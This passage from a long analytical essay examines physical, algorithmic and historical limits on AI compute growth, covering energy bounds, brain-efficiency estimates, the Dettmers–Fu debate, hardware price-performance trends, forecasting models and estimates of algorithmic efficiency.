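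A later review, *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives a more pessimistic floor for CMOS of around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation and describes progress as already flattening near it. Yet it cites Ho and colleagues, whose central estimate works out at 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation and 3.4 for a 16-bit one. Rubin's advertised peak already corresponds to about 40 femtojoules per operation, so whatever the 100 femtojoules refers to, it can't be a floor for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

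The energy ceiling also limits price-performance. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years took about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became free, the same money would therefore buy eleven times as much calculation, and any further gain would have to come from efficiency. Combined with the 207-fold efficiency gain still available, that allows an improvement of about 2,300 times. Chip performance per dollar has recently grown by 49 per cent a year, a rate that would reach this limit in about 19 years, and sooner in practice because chips will not be free. So on ordinary silicon, with electricity at its present price, the strong form of the premise will probably fail for price-performance within a generation. The middle form is more secure, since a 200-fold gain over two decades would still be a substantial improvement.

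The estimate covers only conventional digital chips. Ho and colleagues left out optical connections, analogue circuits, carbon nanotubes and designs that calculate inside the memory. They also left out reversible computing, the one approach that could in principle get past Landauer's limit.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can calculate without erasing any. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the information about which one is lost. A reversible gate produces enough output to reconstruct its inputs. Reversible hardware would charge and discharge its transistors gradually, which makes it slower but recovers most of the energy that a conventional chip loses as heat. It would also have to store its intermediate results or run the calculation backwards to clear them.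 Ho and colleagues note that engineers would have to redesign the devices substantially to cope with differences in signal delay. Doing the same work in the same time takes more of these slower chips, so reversible computing looks attractive mainly if chips become cheap and energy is the main expense.

### The brain as evidence

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a physical system using that much power can have human intelligence. How efficient the brain is as a computer depends on how much calculation it does, which nobody knows precisely. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating it. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. His estimates from counting the brain's signalling events ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷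 FLOP per second, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at just under 10 per cent.

Estimates of the brain's computation differ because they count different things. Sharma uses 10¹⁶, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and explains that counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives a low figure. Adding the processing inside each neuron's branches, and then the slower chemical signals, raises it by orders of magnitude. Landauer's limit still caps a brain that computes irreversibly, since 20 watts is enough for only about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second.

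| System | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, peak | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Rubin, 4-bit, peak | 2.5 × 10¹³ |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Brain at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| CMOS ceiling, 4-bit (Ho and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Landauer's limit at 5 erasures per 4-bit operation | 7 × 10¹⁹ |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one and a synapse performs neither. By Carlsmith's preferred figure, the brain is only twice as efficient as Rubin at its peak. Sharma instead estimates that the brain is between about 30 and 3,000 times more efficient than AI hardware. His estimate is higher because he assumes the brain does more calculation and counts only 10¹² operations per joule for AI hardware in real use, after accounting for cooling, memory access and idle time.

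A chip at the CMOS ceiling could perform about 10¹⁷ 4-bit operations a second on 20 watts, which is the top of Carlsmith's main range for the brain. The physics of ordinary silicon therefore gives no strong reason to think that machines must fall short of human intelligence. Machines can also use more than 20 watts. Sharma estimates that the world's AI hardware in 2024 could perform as many operations per second as 100,000 to 10 million brains. Davidson and colleagues calculate that AI chips could use about 300,000 times as much energy as they do now if their share of electricity rose a hundredfold and solar power on Earth expanded as far as it could. These figures cover only raw calculation. The brain also has the right algorithms, and knowing that such algorithms exist does not tell us what they are.

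### Dettmers, Fu and the cost of moving data

Computers now use more energy to fetch data from memory than to calculate with it. According to figures collected by Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules), while reading a single bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. Chips reduce the energy spent on fetching by using each number many times each time it is fetched.

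In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025) argues against superintelligence from the principle that computation is physical. Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and is known for shrinking the number formats that models use. Useful processing, he argues, has to bring distant information together and then combine it locally. Smaller transistors make the local work more efficient, but he holds that the resources needed to move information grow with the square of the distance. For example, a processor's small and large caches use the same memory technology, but the large ones are slower because they are further from the core. Memory already takes up most of the area on a modern chip. Engineers could easily put 10¹⁹ FLOP per second on a chip, he writes, but the memory could never supply data fast enough to use it.

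He then argues that graphics processors peaked in performance per cost around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, faster memory stacked beside the processor, then 8-bit and finally 4-bit arithmetic. He has a point about number formats, which can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 1. He thinks the only remaining gains were from better engineering of whole racks of chips, and that these would run out in 2026 or 2027.

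Dettmers argues that linear progress takes exponentially growing resources, much as Thompson and colleagues found for chess and weather forecasting. While chips improved exponentially, they offset this growth, and developers could buy steady progress at a roughly steady cost. Without better chips, the cost of steady progress rises exponentially. Dettmers concluded in December 2025 that "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" were left. In his view, a superintelligence would not restore the trend, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is close to physically optimal and chips have little room left to improve. It could fill gaps in what machines can do but would not advance the frontier.

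He adds that human intelligence has also hit a physical limit, because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains and her gut could not supply enough energy if brains were larger. This may be right about humans, but it doesn't carry over to computers. A mother can digest only a few thousand kilocalories a day, whereas a company can connect a data centre to another power station.

Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the computing company Together AI, replied within days. As Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case, leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 used only about 20 per cent of the operations their chips could perform, and chips running finished models often used less than 10 per cent. Better software could recover much of this unused capacity. Fu also called models a lagging indicator, because those of late 2025 had been trained on older chips and the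 effect of clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips was not yet known.

The 20 per cent utilisation figure contradicts Dettmers less than it seems to, because waiting for data is one of the main reasons that chips stand idle. The two men disagree about how much of that waiting better programming can remove. Even perfect utilisation would only multiply useful compute by five, which is one year of growth at the recent rate for frontier training runs. In a January discussion on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they agreed on how useful AI agents had already become.

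A year on, Dettmers's forecast has a mixed record. His claim about individual chips has held up reasonably well. Sharma notes that Rubin's peak operations per joule are not clearly better than those of its predecessor, Blackwell, because power per chip rose from about 1 kilowatt to about 2. But the largest gain was in the speed of moving data in and out of memory, which rose from 8 terabytes a second to 22 and which Dettmers regards as the bottleneck. He had allowed for better memory but expected little from it.

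Epoch AI's figure of 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year since 2023 is hard to reconcile with his claim that performance per dollar peaked in 2018, even if some of the gain comes from features he counts as one-off. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis (2026), a firm that studies the chip industry, reported that Amazon's Trainium3 offered better performance for its total cost than Nvidia's GB300, with high utilisation of both its arithmetic units and its memory, which is encouraging for Fu. Part of the advantage may be that Amazon charges itself less than Nvidia charges its customers. That is good for buyers, but it is not a technical advance and can't continue for long.

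Scaling has not stopped either. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute was growing fivefold a year, although that figure is an average since 2020 and would be slow to reflect a recent slowdown. The second of Dettmers's two years runs to the end of 2027, so that part of the forecast cannot be judged yet. In an earlier comment, quoted in *comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, he similarly expected computing to hit all its hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years".

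Dettmers's suggestion that AI progress might be reaching a plateau has held up poorly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. It is unclear how much of this came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, and Dettmers had allowed for gains from better methods. But he had also written that no meaningful innovation is possible within an established field, because people have already thought of most things. Some of the October results overturned beliefs about computation in fields that specialists had studied for half a century.

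### Proven limits on algorithms

Software has no general counterpart to Landauer's limit, but mathematicians can sometimes prove a lower bound for a particular task. A lower bound is a minimum number of steps that every possible method needs, including methods nobody has thought of. For example, finding the largest of *N* numbers by comparing them in pairs takes at least *N* − 1 comparisons, because every number except the largest must be ruled out and each comparison can rule out only one.

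Proofs that no faster method exists are rare. More often, a method goes unbeaten for decades and experts come to believe it is optimal. This happened with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Computing it directly takes about *N*² operations for *N* samples. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about *N* log *N*. For a million samples, that is roughly 20 million operations instead of a trillion. Mathematicians have proved that *N* log *N* operations are necessary, but only under restrictions. For example, Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 bound applies to methods that never multiply by a constant larger than one.

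In October 2026 OpenAI posted an AI-generated algorithm for Fourier transforms that beats *N* log *N*, though only "in some VERY theoretical sense" (Cook, 2026, *Faster Fourier Transform*). *What AI math is like* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) explains how the same idea speeds up the multiplication of very long whole numbers, which relies on Fourier transforms. The algorithm arranges the data in a grid with many dimensions, each a different prime number long, so that one large transform becomes many small ones. It carries out matching steps along several dimensions at once instead of working through them in turn. These combined steps form a simpler operation called a Walsh transform, and the algorithm can do a huge batch of Walsh transforms with slightly less work than doing them separately.

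For multiplying whole numbers, the first improvement on the old record of *n* log *n* was very small. It lowered the exponent on the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 2⁻¹⁸², a number that begins with more than fifty nines after the decimal point. David Harvey, who had co-discovered the old record, still called this an enormous advance. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) explains that people had widely believed *n* log *n* to be optimal, and that the improvements leading up to it had each been smaller than any fixed power of log *n*.

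Seven weeks later, OpenAI settled the matter for the Fourier transform. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the standard model OpenAI used, a linear circuit, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two values already available. OpenAI proved that the minimum number of steps is about *N* times the square root of log *N*, which is below the bound that nearly everyone had treated as final. An algorithm can get arbitrarily close to this minimum, ignoring constant factors, and no circuit can do better, even if its weights can be any constants. The proof assistant Lean has checked both results.

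The episode shows why a limit should not be inferred from a long record of failure to improve. However, neither half of the result has much bearing on the cost of AI. With a million samples, taking the square root of the logarithm only reduces a factor of roughly 20 to one of 4.5. Maier therefore puts the saving at four- or fivefold at most, before constant factors that may cancel it out. Buterin calls most of the new algorithms "galactic", the mathematicians' word for algorithms that are faster only on problems far too large to occur. The model also ignores data movement, which dominates the running time of real FFT programs just as it dominates the energy budget of a chip. Most language models do not use Fourier transforms, although the training of some alternative designs does, such as the state-space models that Hazy Research discusses in *Efficient language models as arithmetic circuits*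 (2024).

Matrix multiplication is a better test, because language models spend most of their operations on it. On the same day in November, OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows as *n*^(9/4). The schoolbook method takes *n*³ steps, the best known exponent in 2024 was about 2.371, and many researchers had expected the true exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) also reports that matrices of any size *n* require at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that minimum is 500 million, while the schoolbook method, which AI chips essentially follow, uses a trillion. The proven limit leaves room for at most a 2,000-fold reduction at this size, and the obstacles to achieving it are constant factors and the movement of data.

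Even a tight bound would reveal little about training, because it would fix the compute needed for one matrix multiplication but not how many multiplications a model needs. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the general point that complexity theory deals mostly with exact, fully general solutions to problems as their size grows without limit. Training, by contrast, can end with any settings that make the model perform well, and developers are free to change the model's design, data or arithmetic precision. Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the compute needed to produce a system as capable as a person.

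There is no proof of how efficient software can become, so the brain again serves as the benchmark. Davidson and colleagues estimate that human learning over a lifetime takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, based on a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years. They assume that a model two generations after GPT-4 would need 10²⁹ FLOP. If that model learned about as much as a person, software could still improve at least 100,000-fold. They add another four to twelve orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to work with biological materials, and they settle on about thirteen in total.

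They presented this as a rough estimate, and it depends heavily on its assumptions. Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If a run of that size were enough to match a person, the estimate would fall by more than two orders of magnitude, and Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power could shift it by two more in either direction. The comparison also leaves out evolution's contribution. A newborn's brain has structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and engineers who lack it may have to search for part of it themselves.

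## The historical record of computing hardware

Physics and mathematics allow for much better computers, but they don't determine how fast engineers will build them. The best evidence on that is how fast computers have improved so far, which depends on whether one measures transistor counts, clock speed, energy use or cost.

### Transistor counts and clock speeds

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, pointed out that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. Adding components to a chip lowers the cost per component until so many chips come out faulty that the cost rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, which would mean 65,000 components by 1975.

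That forecast turned out roughly right. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, attributed the growth to three causes: larger chips, smaller components, and layouts that wasted less space. Little wasted space was left, so he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years from about 1980. The transistor counts that Thorstad cites for 1972 and 2022 imply one doubling every 2.0 years. Chip companies helped make the prediction come true by planning their products around it and spending more and more on research to keep up with it.

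A larger number of transistors does not by itself make a chip faster. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why the two had gone together. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor *k*. Its capacitance then falls by *k*, and it can switch *k* times as often. The power it uses is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × switching rate

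which falls by *k* × *k*² ÷ *k*, or *k*². The same area now holds *k*² times as many transistors, so the heat from each square millimetre stays constant. For about thirty years this recipe, Dennard scaling, gave engineers chips that were denser and faster but no harder to cool.

Dennard scaling, the practice of lowering voltage in step with transistor size, stopped working in the mid-2000s, when voltages had come down to about one volt. A switched-off transistor still leaks some current, and the leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on, so operating voltages could not keep falling. At a fixed voltage, shrinking a transistor and running it *k* times as fast leaves its power unchanged but raises the heat per square millimetre by *k*². With the usual *k* of 1.4, the heat doubles in every generation. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz version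 of its Pentium 4 processor. Clock speeds had risen about 5,000-fold since Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, to 3.8 gigahertz. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 gigahertz.

Transistor counts kept doubling all the same, and designers used the extra transistors to run more processors in parallel. This helped neural networks a great deal, because most of their multiplications can happen at the same time, much as in the "ultraparallel" machine that Good expected. It did little for programs whose steps must run one after another.

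### Energy and cost over the long run

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues published the best-known series on energy efficiency in 2011. They estimated how many calculations a computer running at full load performs per kilowatt-hour, and found that the number had doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009. Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000, which is consistent with voltages no longer falling. This slowdown reduced the improvement per decade from about 83-fold to about 14-fold.

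In a 2007 paper, the economist William Nordhaus went back further, comparing the cost of a standard set of calculations from clerks with pencils through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the standard used. Optimists like this series because progress continued through several changes of technology, so the trend need not end with silicon. But Nordhaus also found that progress was far slower before a major break around the Second World War. Fast exponential improvement therefore began only in the 1940s, and the record doesn't rule out another long slow period.

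The table below shows how much doubling times differ between measures. The two rows for AI processors come from a 2023 Epoch AI study of 47 chips, which the electronics site ALLPCB reposted.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1972–2022 | 2.0 years |
| Clock speed | 1971–2004 | 2.7 years |
| Clock speed | 2004–2024 | about 28 years |
| Calculations per kilowatt-hour | 1946–2009 | 1.6 years |
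| Calculations per kilowatt-hour | after 2000 | 2.6 years |
| Arithmetic speed of AI processors | 2010–2023 | 2.3 years |
| Memory of AI processors | 2010–2023 | about 4 years |

Someone who measured progress in computing by clock speed alone would have concluded in 2005 that it had ended. Transistor counts alone overstate progress, because each new transistor now brings less speed and a smaller energy saving than it did in 1990.

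### The price-performance of AI chips

For AI, the measure closest to the strong form of the premise is performance per dollar. Epoch AI's growth rate of 49 per cent a year is an average over two very different periods. From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year. It then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. The average performance per dollar of the chips customers bought rose by 23 per cent from 2023 to 2024 and by 91 per cent from 2024 to 2025.

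The series covers the twelve quarters to December 2025, so it includes only one change of chip generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a lower growth rate of about 40 per cent a year, because nearly a third of the spending in early 2023 went on a mix of chips, including Google's, that offered better value on average than the H100.

Some of the gain in performance per dollar did not come from engineering. The H100 delivered a quarter more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023 because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation reduced the real price further. Profit margins also affect the comparison between chips. Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times the H100's performance per dollar in these figures, partly because Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners rather than what an outside customer would pay.

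A longer comparison gives a similar rate. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times as high, which over nine years is again an improvement of 49 per cent a year.

### How much came from one-off changes

A large part of this improvement came from the kind of one-off change that Dettmers described. Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the width of the numbers in bits. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as wide gets the same score. The P100's narrowest floating-point format was 16 bits and the GB300's is 4, so the improvement per dollar counted in operations alone is four times larger, about 150-fold.

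Circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication are the other big one-off. The P100 had none. According to the study that ALLPCB reposted, 16-bit arithmetic on such circuits is roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Halving the width should account for a factor of two, which leaves about five for the circuits. The 150-fold improvement then breaks down as follows:

4 (narrower numbers) × 5 (dedicated circuits) × 7 (everything else) ≈ 150

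On a logarithmic scale, lower-precision numbers and dedicated circuits accounted for about 60 per cent of the improvement. Everything else, including denser transistors, larger chips and changes in price, produced a sevenfold gain in nine years, or about 25 per cent a year. This split is rough, because the tenfold figure rests on limited data and the benefit of dedicated circuits has varied between chips. Still, 25 per cent a year is a better guide than 49 per cent to the rate of improvement once designers can no longer reduce precision or specialise circuits further.

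Counting bit-operations also doesn't remove the whole effect of narrower numbers. Nvidia rates the GB300 at about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second but only 5 quadrillion 8-bit ones, so it performs 50% more bit-operations per second in the 4-bit format. Epoch AI's score for the chip is consistent with the 4-bit rate. By that score, the GB300 gives 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. At 8 bits it would give about 1.6 times, less than the earlier GB200's 1.8. Buyers whose models need more than 4-bit precision therefore got no improvement in arithmetic performance per dollar from the newer chip, though they did get more memory.

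### Memory, communication and inference

During inference, when a trained model is being used, extra memory can help more than extra arithmetic capacity. An AI agent writing software may hold hundreds of thousands of tokens of earlier work in memory and consult them for every new token. The chip therefore spends much of its time reading from memory, which faster arithmetic doesn't speed up.

On 9 November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index to capture this. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once on a typical agent task. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (Darth Sahara, 2026) on the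 Russian technology site iXBT.

On this measure the recent hardware looks far better. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times its 8-bit arithmetic speed. The connections between chips also matter. Nvidia sells nearly the same processor in groups of 8 and 72, and each processor has 1.9 times the capacity in the larger groups.

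Epoch AI then applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far. According to its *AI chips*, their combined inference capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while their combined arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. Most of both increases came from the growing number of chips. Inference capacity per unit of arithmetic speed rose about 1.8-fold, a gain that arithmetic speed alone doesn't measure.

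There are three reasons not to extend the 4.6-fold rate into the future. First, it comes from a model of the hardware, and when Epoch AI checked the model against a GB300 running Kimi K3, the actual throughput was about half the calculated figure. Second, the index covers only work with very long contexts, which favours the chips that Nvidia built for it. Third, the jump from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large. Darth Sahara reports that it multiplied inference capacity per chip by eight, while for the next step, to Vera Rubin, the factor is about 2.2 in Epoch AI's model.

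Nvidia's own figure for that step is very different. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) reports that Vera Rubin systems deliver up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt when running AI agents. The two figures measure different things, but lower power consumption can't explain the gap, since each Rubin chip draws more power than its predecessor.

A likelier explanation is the speed at which each user receives an answer. In results that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking body, published in November, a Vera Rubin system handling 1,536 requests at once produced 48,929 tokens per second. Each user received only 32 tokens per second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests at once, each user received 161 tokens per second, but the total fell to 804. A newer system will look far better than an older one if the two are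 compared at a per-user speed that the older one can barely reach, and the "up to" figure may reflect such a comparison.

Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52 per cent of the cost of AI chip components at the start of 2024 to 63 per cent in May 2026. Further gains of this kind therefore depend on memory, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic performance.

### What chipmakers plan

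TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process at the end of 2025. (The name no longer refers to the size of anything on the chip.) In April 2025 the company announced a successor, A14, for 2028. TSMC promised that A14 would offer up to 15 per cent more speed than the 2-nanometre process at the same power, or up to 30 per cent less power at the same speed, and over 20 per cent more logic in the same area.

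If density rose by 20 per cent and power use fell by 30 per cent every three years, density would double in about eleven years and energy efficiency in about six. Both are much slower than the two-year doubling of Moore's law, and TSMC has no obvious reason to understate its plans.

The rest of the planned improvement comes from putting more silicon in each package. The same announcement included packages for 2027 with 9.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and room for twelve or more stacks of memory. Nvidia's roadmap of March 2025 has a new product every year: Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Larger packages make each product faster and save energy on communication, but the extra silicon also costs more, so performance per dollar improves less than speed does.

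### How well extrapolation has worked

Experts have doubted Moore's law for decades, but so far simple extrapolation has usually been more accurate than their predictions. This could be luck, or hindsight, since people tend to forget exponential trends that failed. Two studies tested extrapolation on many technologies at once.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the costs and production volumes of 62 products, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They placed themselves in a past year, fitted a formula to the earlier data alone, forecast the later costs, and measured the error. They repeated this for each possible year and for six formulas. Two of these matter most:

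- Moore's law, in its general form, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each year.
- Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The sixth formula, a combination of the two suggested by Nordhaus, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it. Errors grew with the forecast horizon, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 2.5 percentage points a year. Using data up to 2009, the team forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

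The two laws nearly tied because production had grown exponentially in almost every case, and under exponential growth they predict the same thing. Suppose cumulative production doubles every year and cost halves every two years. Cost then halves with every second doubling of production, and the data fit both laws equally well. If production growth now slows to one doubling every two years, Moore's law still predicts that cost will halve in two years, while Wright's law predicts that this will take four. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast was wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

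This ambiguity matters for AI. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If chips improve because companies make and buy so many of them, a fall in investment would slow gains in price-performance as well as growth in the size of training runs. We can't estimate the size of that effect from the historical data, which include very few technologies whose production shrank.

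Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the error bars should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which drifts downwards on average but takes an unpredictable extra step each year. Shocks never wear off in this model, so one bad year leaves the whole later path higher. If the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is

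*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term in the brackets is the accumulation of future shocks. The second arises because the forecaster doesn't know the true drift, and a small mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on only five past changes in cost and reaching up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with time as the formula predicted, but they were larger than it predicted because years of fast or slow progress tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model fitted well. Beyond eleven years, there was some sign that actual progress was slower than forecast.

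Their choice of technologies makes the method look more reliable than it would be in practice. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14 per cent a year. A forecaster halfway through the record would not have known which ones to drop. The study is good evidence that technologies which keep improving do so at a fairly predictable rate, but much weaker evidence on how often improving technologies stop improving.

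### A ten-year forecast for AI chips

The transistor has one of the longest records in the study, with 37 yearly changes. Its cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year in natural logarithms, or 39 per cent, and *K* was 0.24. The central forecast for ten years ahead is a fall of 5.0 in the logarithm, which would make transistors about 150 times cheaper. The formula gives a variance of 0.24² × (10 + 100/37) = 0.73, and the allowance for runs of good and bad years raises it to 1.32, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.15. The 95 per cent range runs from 16 times cheaper to about 1,400 times cheaper, a span of nearly two orders of magnitude.

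For AI chips the record is shorter and the result less certain. The step from the P100 to the GB300 gives a growth of 0.40 a year in logarithms over nine years. Two chips are too few to measure *K*, but Farmer and Lafond found that technologies which improve faster also fluctuate more, and their fitted line implies a *K* of about 0.32 at this rate. With *m* = 9, the same calculation gives:

| Outcome after ten years | Gain in performance per dollar | Average growth per year |
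|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 55-fold | 49% |
| Two chances in three | 8-fold to 400-fold | 23% to 82% |
| 95 per cent range | 1.1-fold to 2,700-fold | 1% to 120% |

The estimated chance that performance per dollar less than doubles in the decade is about 5 per cent. For hardware, this supports the middle form of the premise fairly strongly. The strong form has less support, because the estimate assumes an even chance that growth will be slower than the recent 49 per cent.

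The true odds for the strong form are probably less than even. The random walk leaves out physical limits, and the top of its range exceeds the roughly 2,300-fold improvement over an H100 that ordinary silicon seems to allow at present electricity prices. It also extrapolates the gains from lower-precision number formats and dedicated circuits as if they could be repeated. Without those gains, improvement is 25 per cent a year, which would compound to about ninefold over ten years, close to the bottom of the two-in-three range.

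## Estimates and experiments on software efficiency

Improvements in chips, which do 25 to 49 per cent more calculation per dollar each year, account for only part of recent progress in AI. Developers have also learned to reach the same performance with less compute. Published estimates of how fast this algorithmic efficiency improves range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year. The data are poor, and researchers disagree about what counts as an improvement in software.

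### Inferring efficiency from released models

Researchers have to infer the efficiency of training methods from released models, because nobody publishes it the way chip makers publish a chip's speed. The simplest way is to fix a level of performance, find the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and see how fast that amount falls. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020, using the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, as the fixed level. By 2019 the best methods needed 44 times less compute to match it, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. A 2022 study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months, with an uncertainty interval of 4 to 25 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines this estimate with three others.

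For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, fitted a formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a scaling law that splits compute into its two ingredients:

error = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable settings in a model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Ho and Besiroglu's team assumed that each year of progress has the effect of multiplying *N* and *D* by constant factors, so a newer model behaves like an older one that was larger and had more data. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. If better methods made a model behave each year as if it were 1.4 times larger and had twice as much data, a developer could therefore match last year's error with 2.8 times less compute. The team's fit to actual data gave an overall rate of about 2.8-fold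 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months.

The formula wrongly assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit attributes gains from better methods to compute. If small laboratories make up for a lack of chips with better methods, the error goes the other way. Parker Whitfill raised this objection in 2025. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho concedes that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than his own paper's estimate, and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With updated data, the 95 per cent interval for his estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

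Benchmarks cause another difficulty. Models master most of them within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models can then appear on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The next step was to separate compute from methods:

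ability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

The term *b* represents the quality of the methods. The team estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share their data and training recipe. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

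That result is very sensitive to *k*. A smaller *k* raises the estimate in two ways, because it attributes more of the improvement to methods and makes each unit of ability equivalent to more compute. The estimate is fourfold a year with Llama 2's *k* of 0.20 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1's *k* of 0.12. Across the three generations, the intervals range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Total ability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so on the central estimate methods accounted for a little over half of the progress and extra compute for the rest.

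Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute a much larger share of performance to compute. In data on 809 models, they found that methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4-fold a year. But compute at the top of their data rose nearly 5,000-fold, so they attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute.

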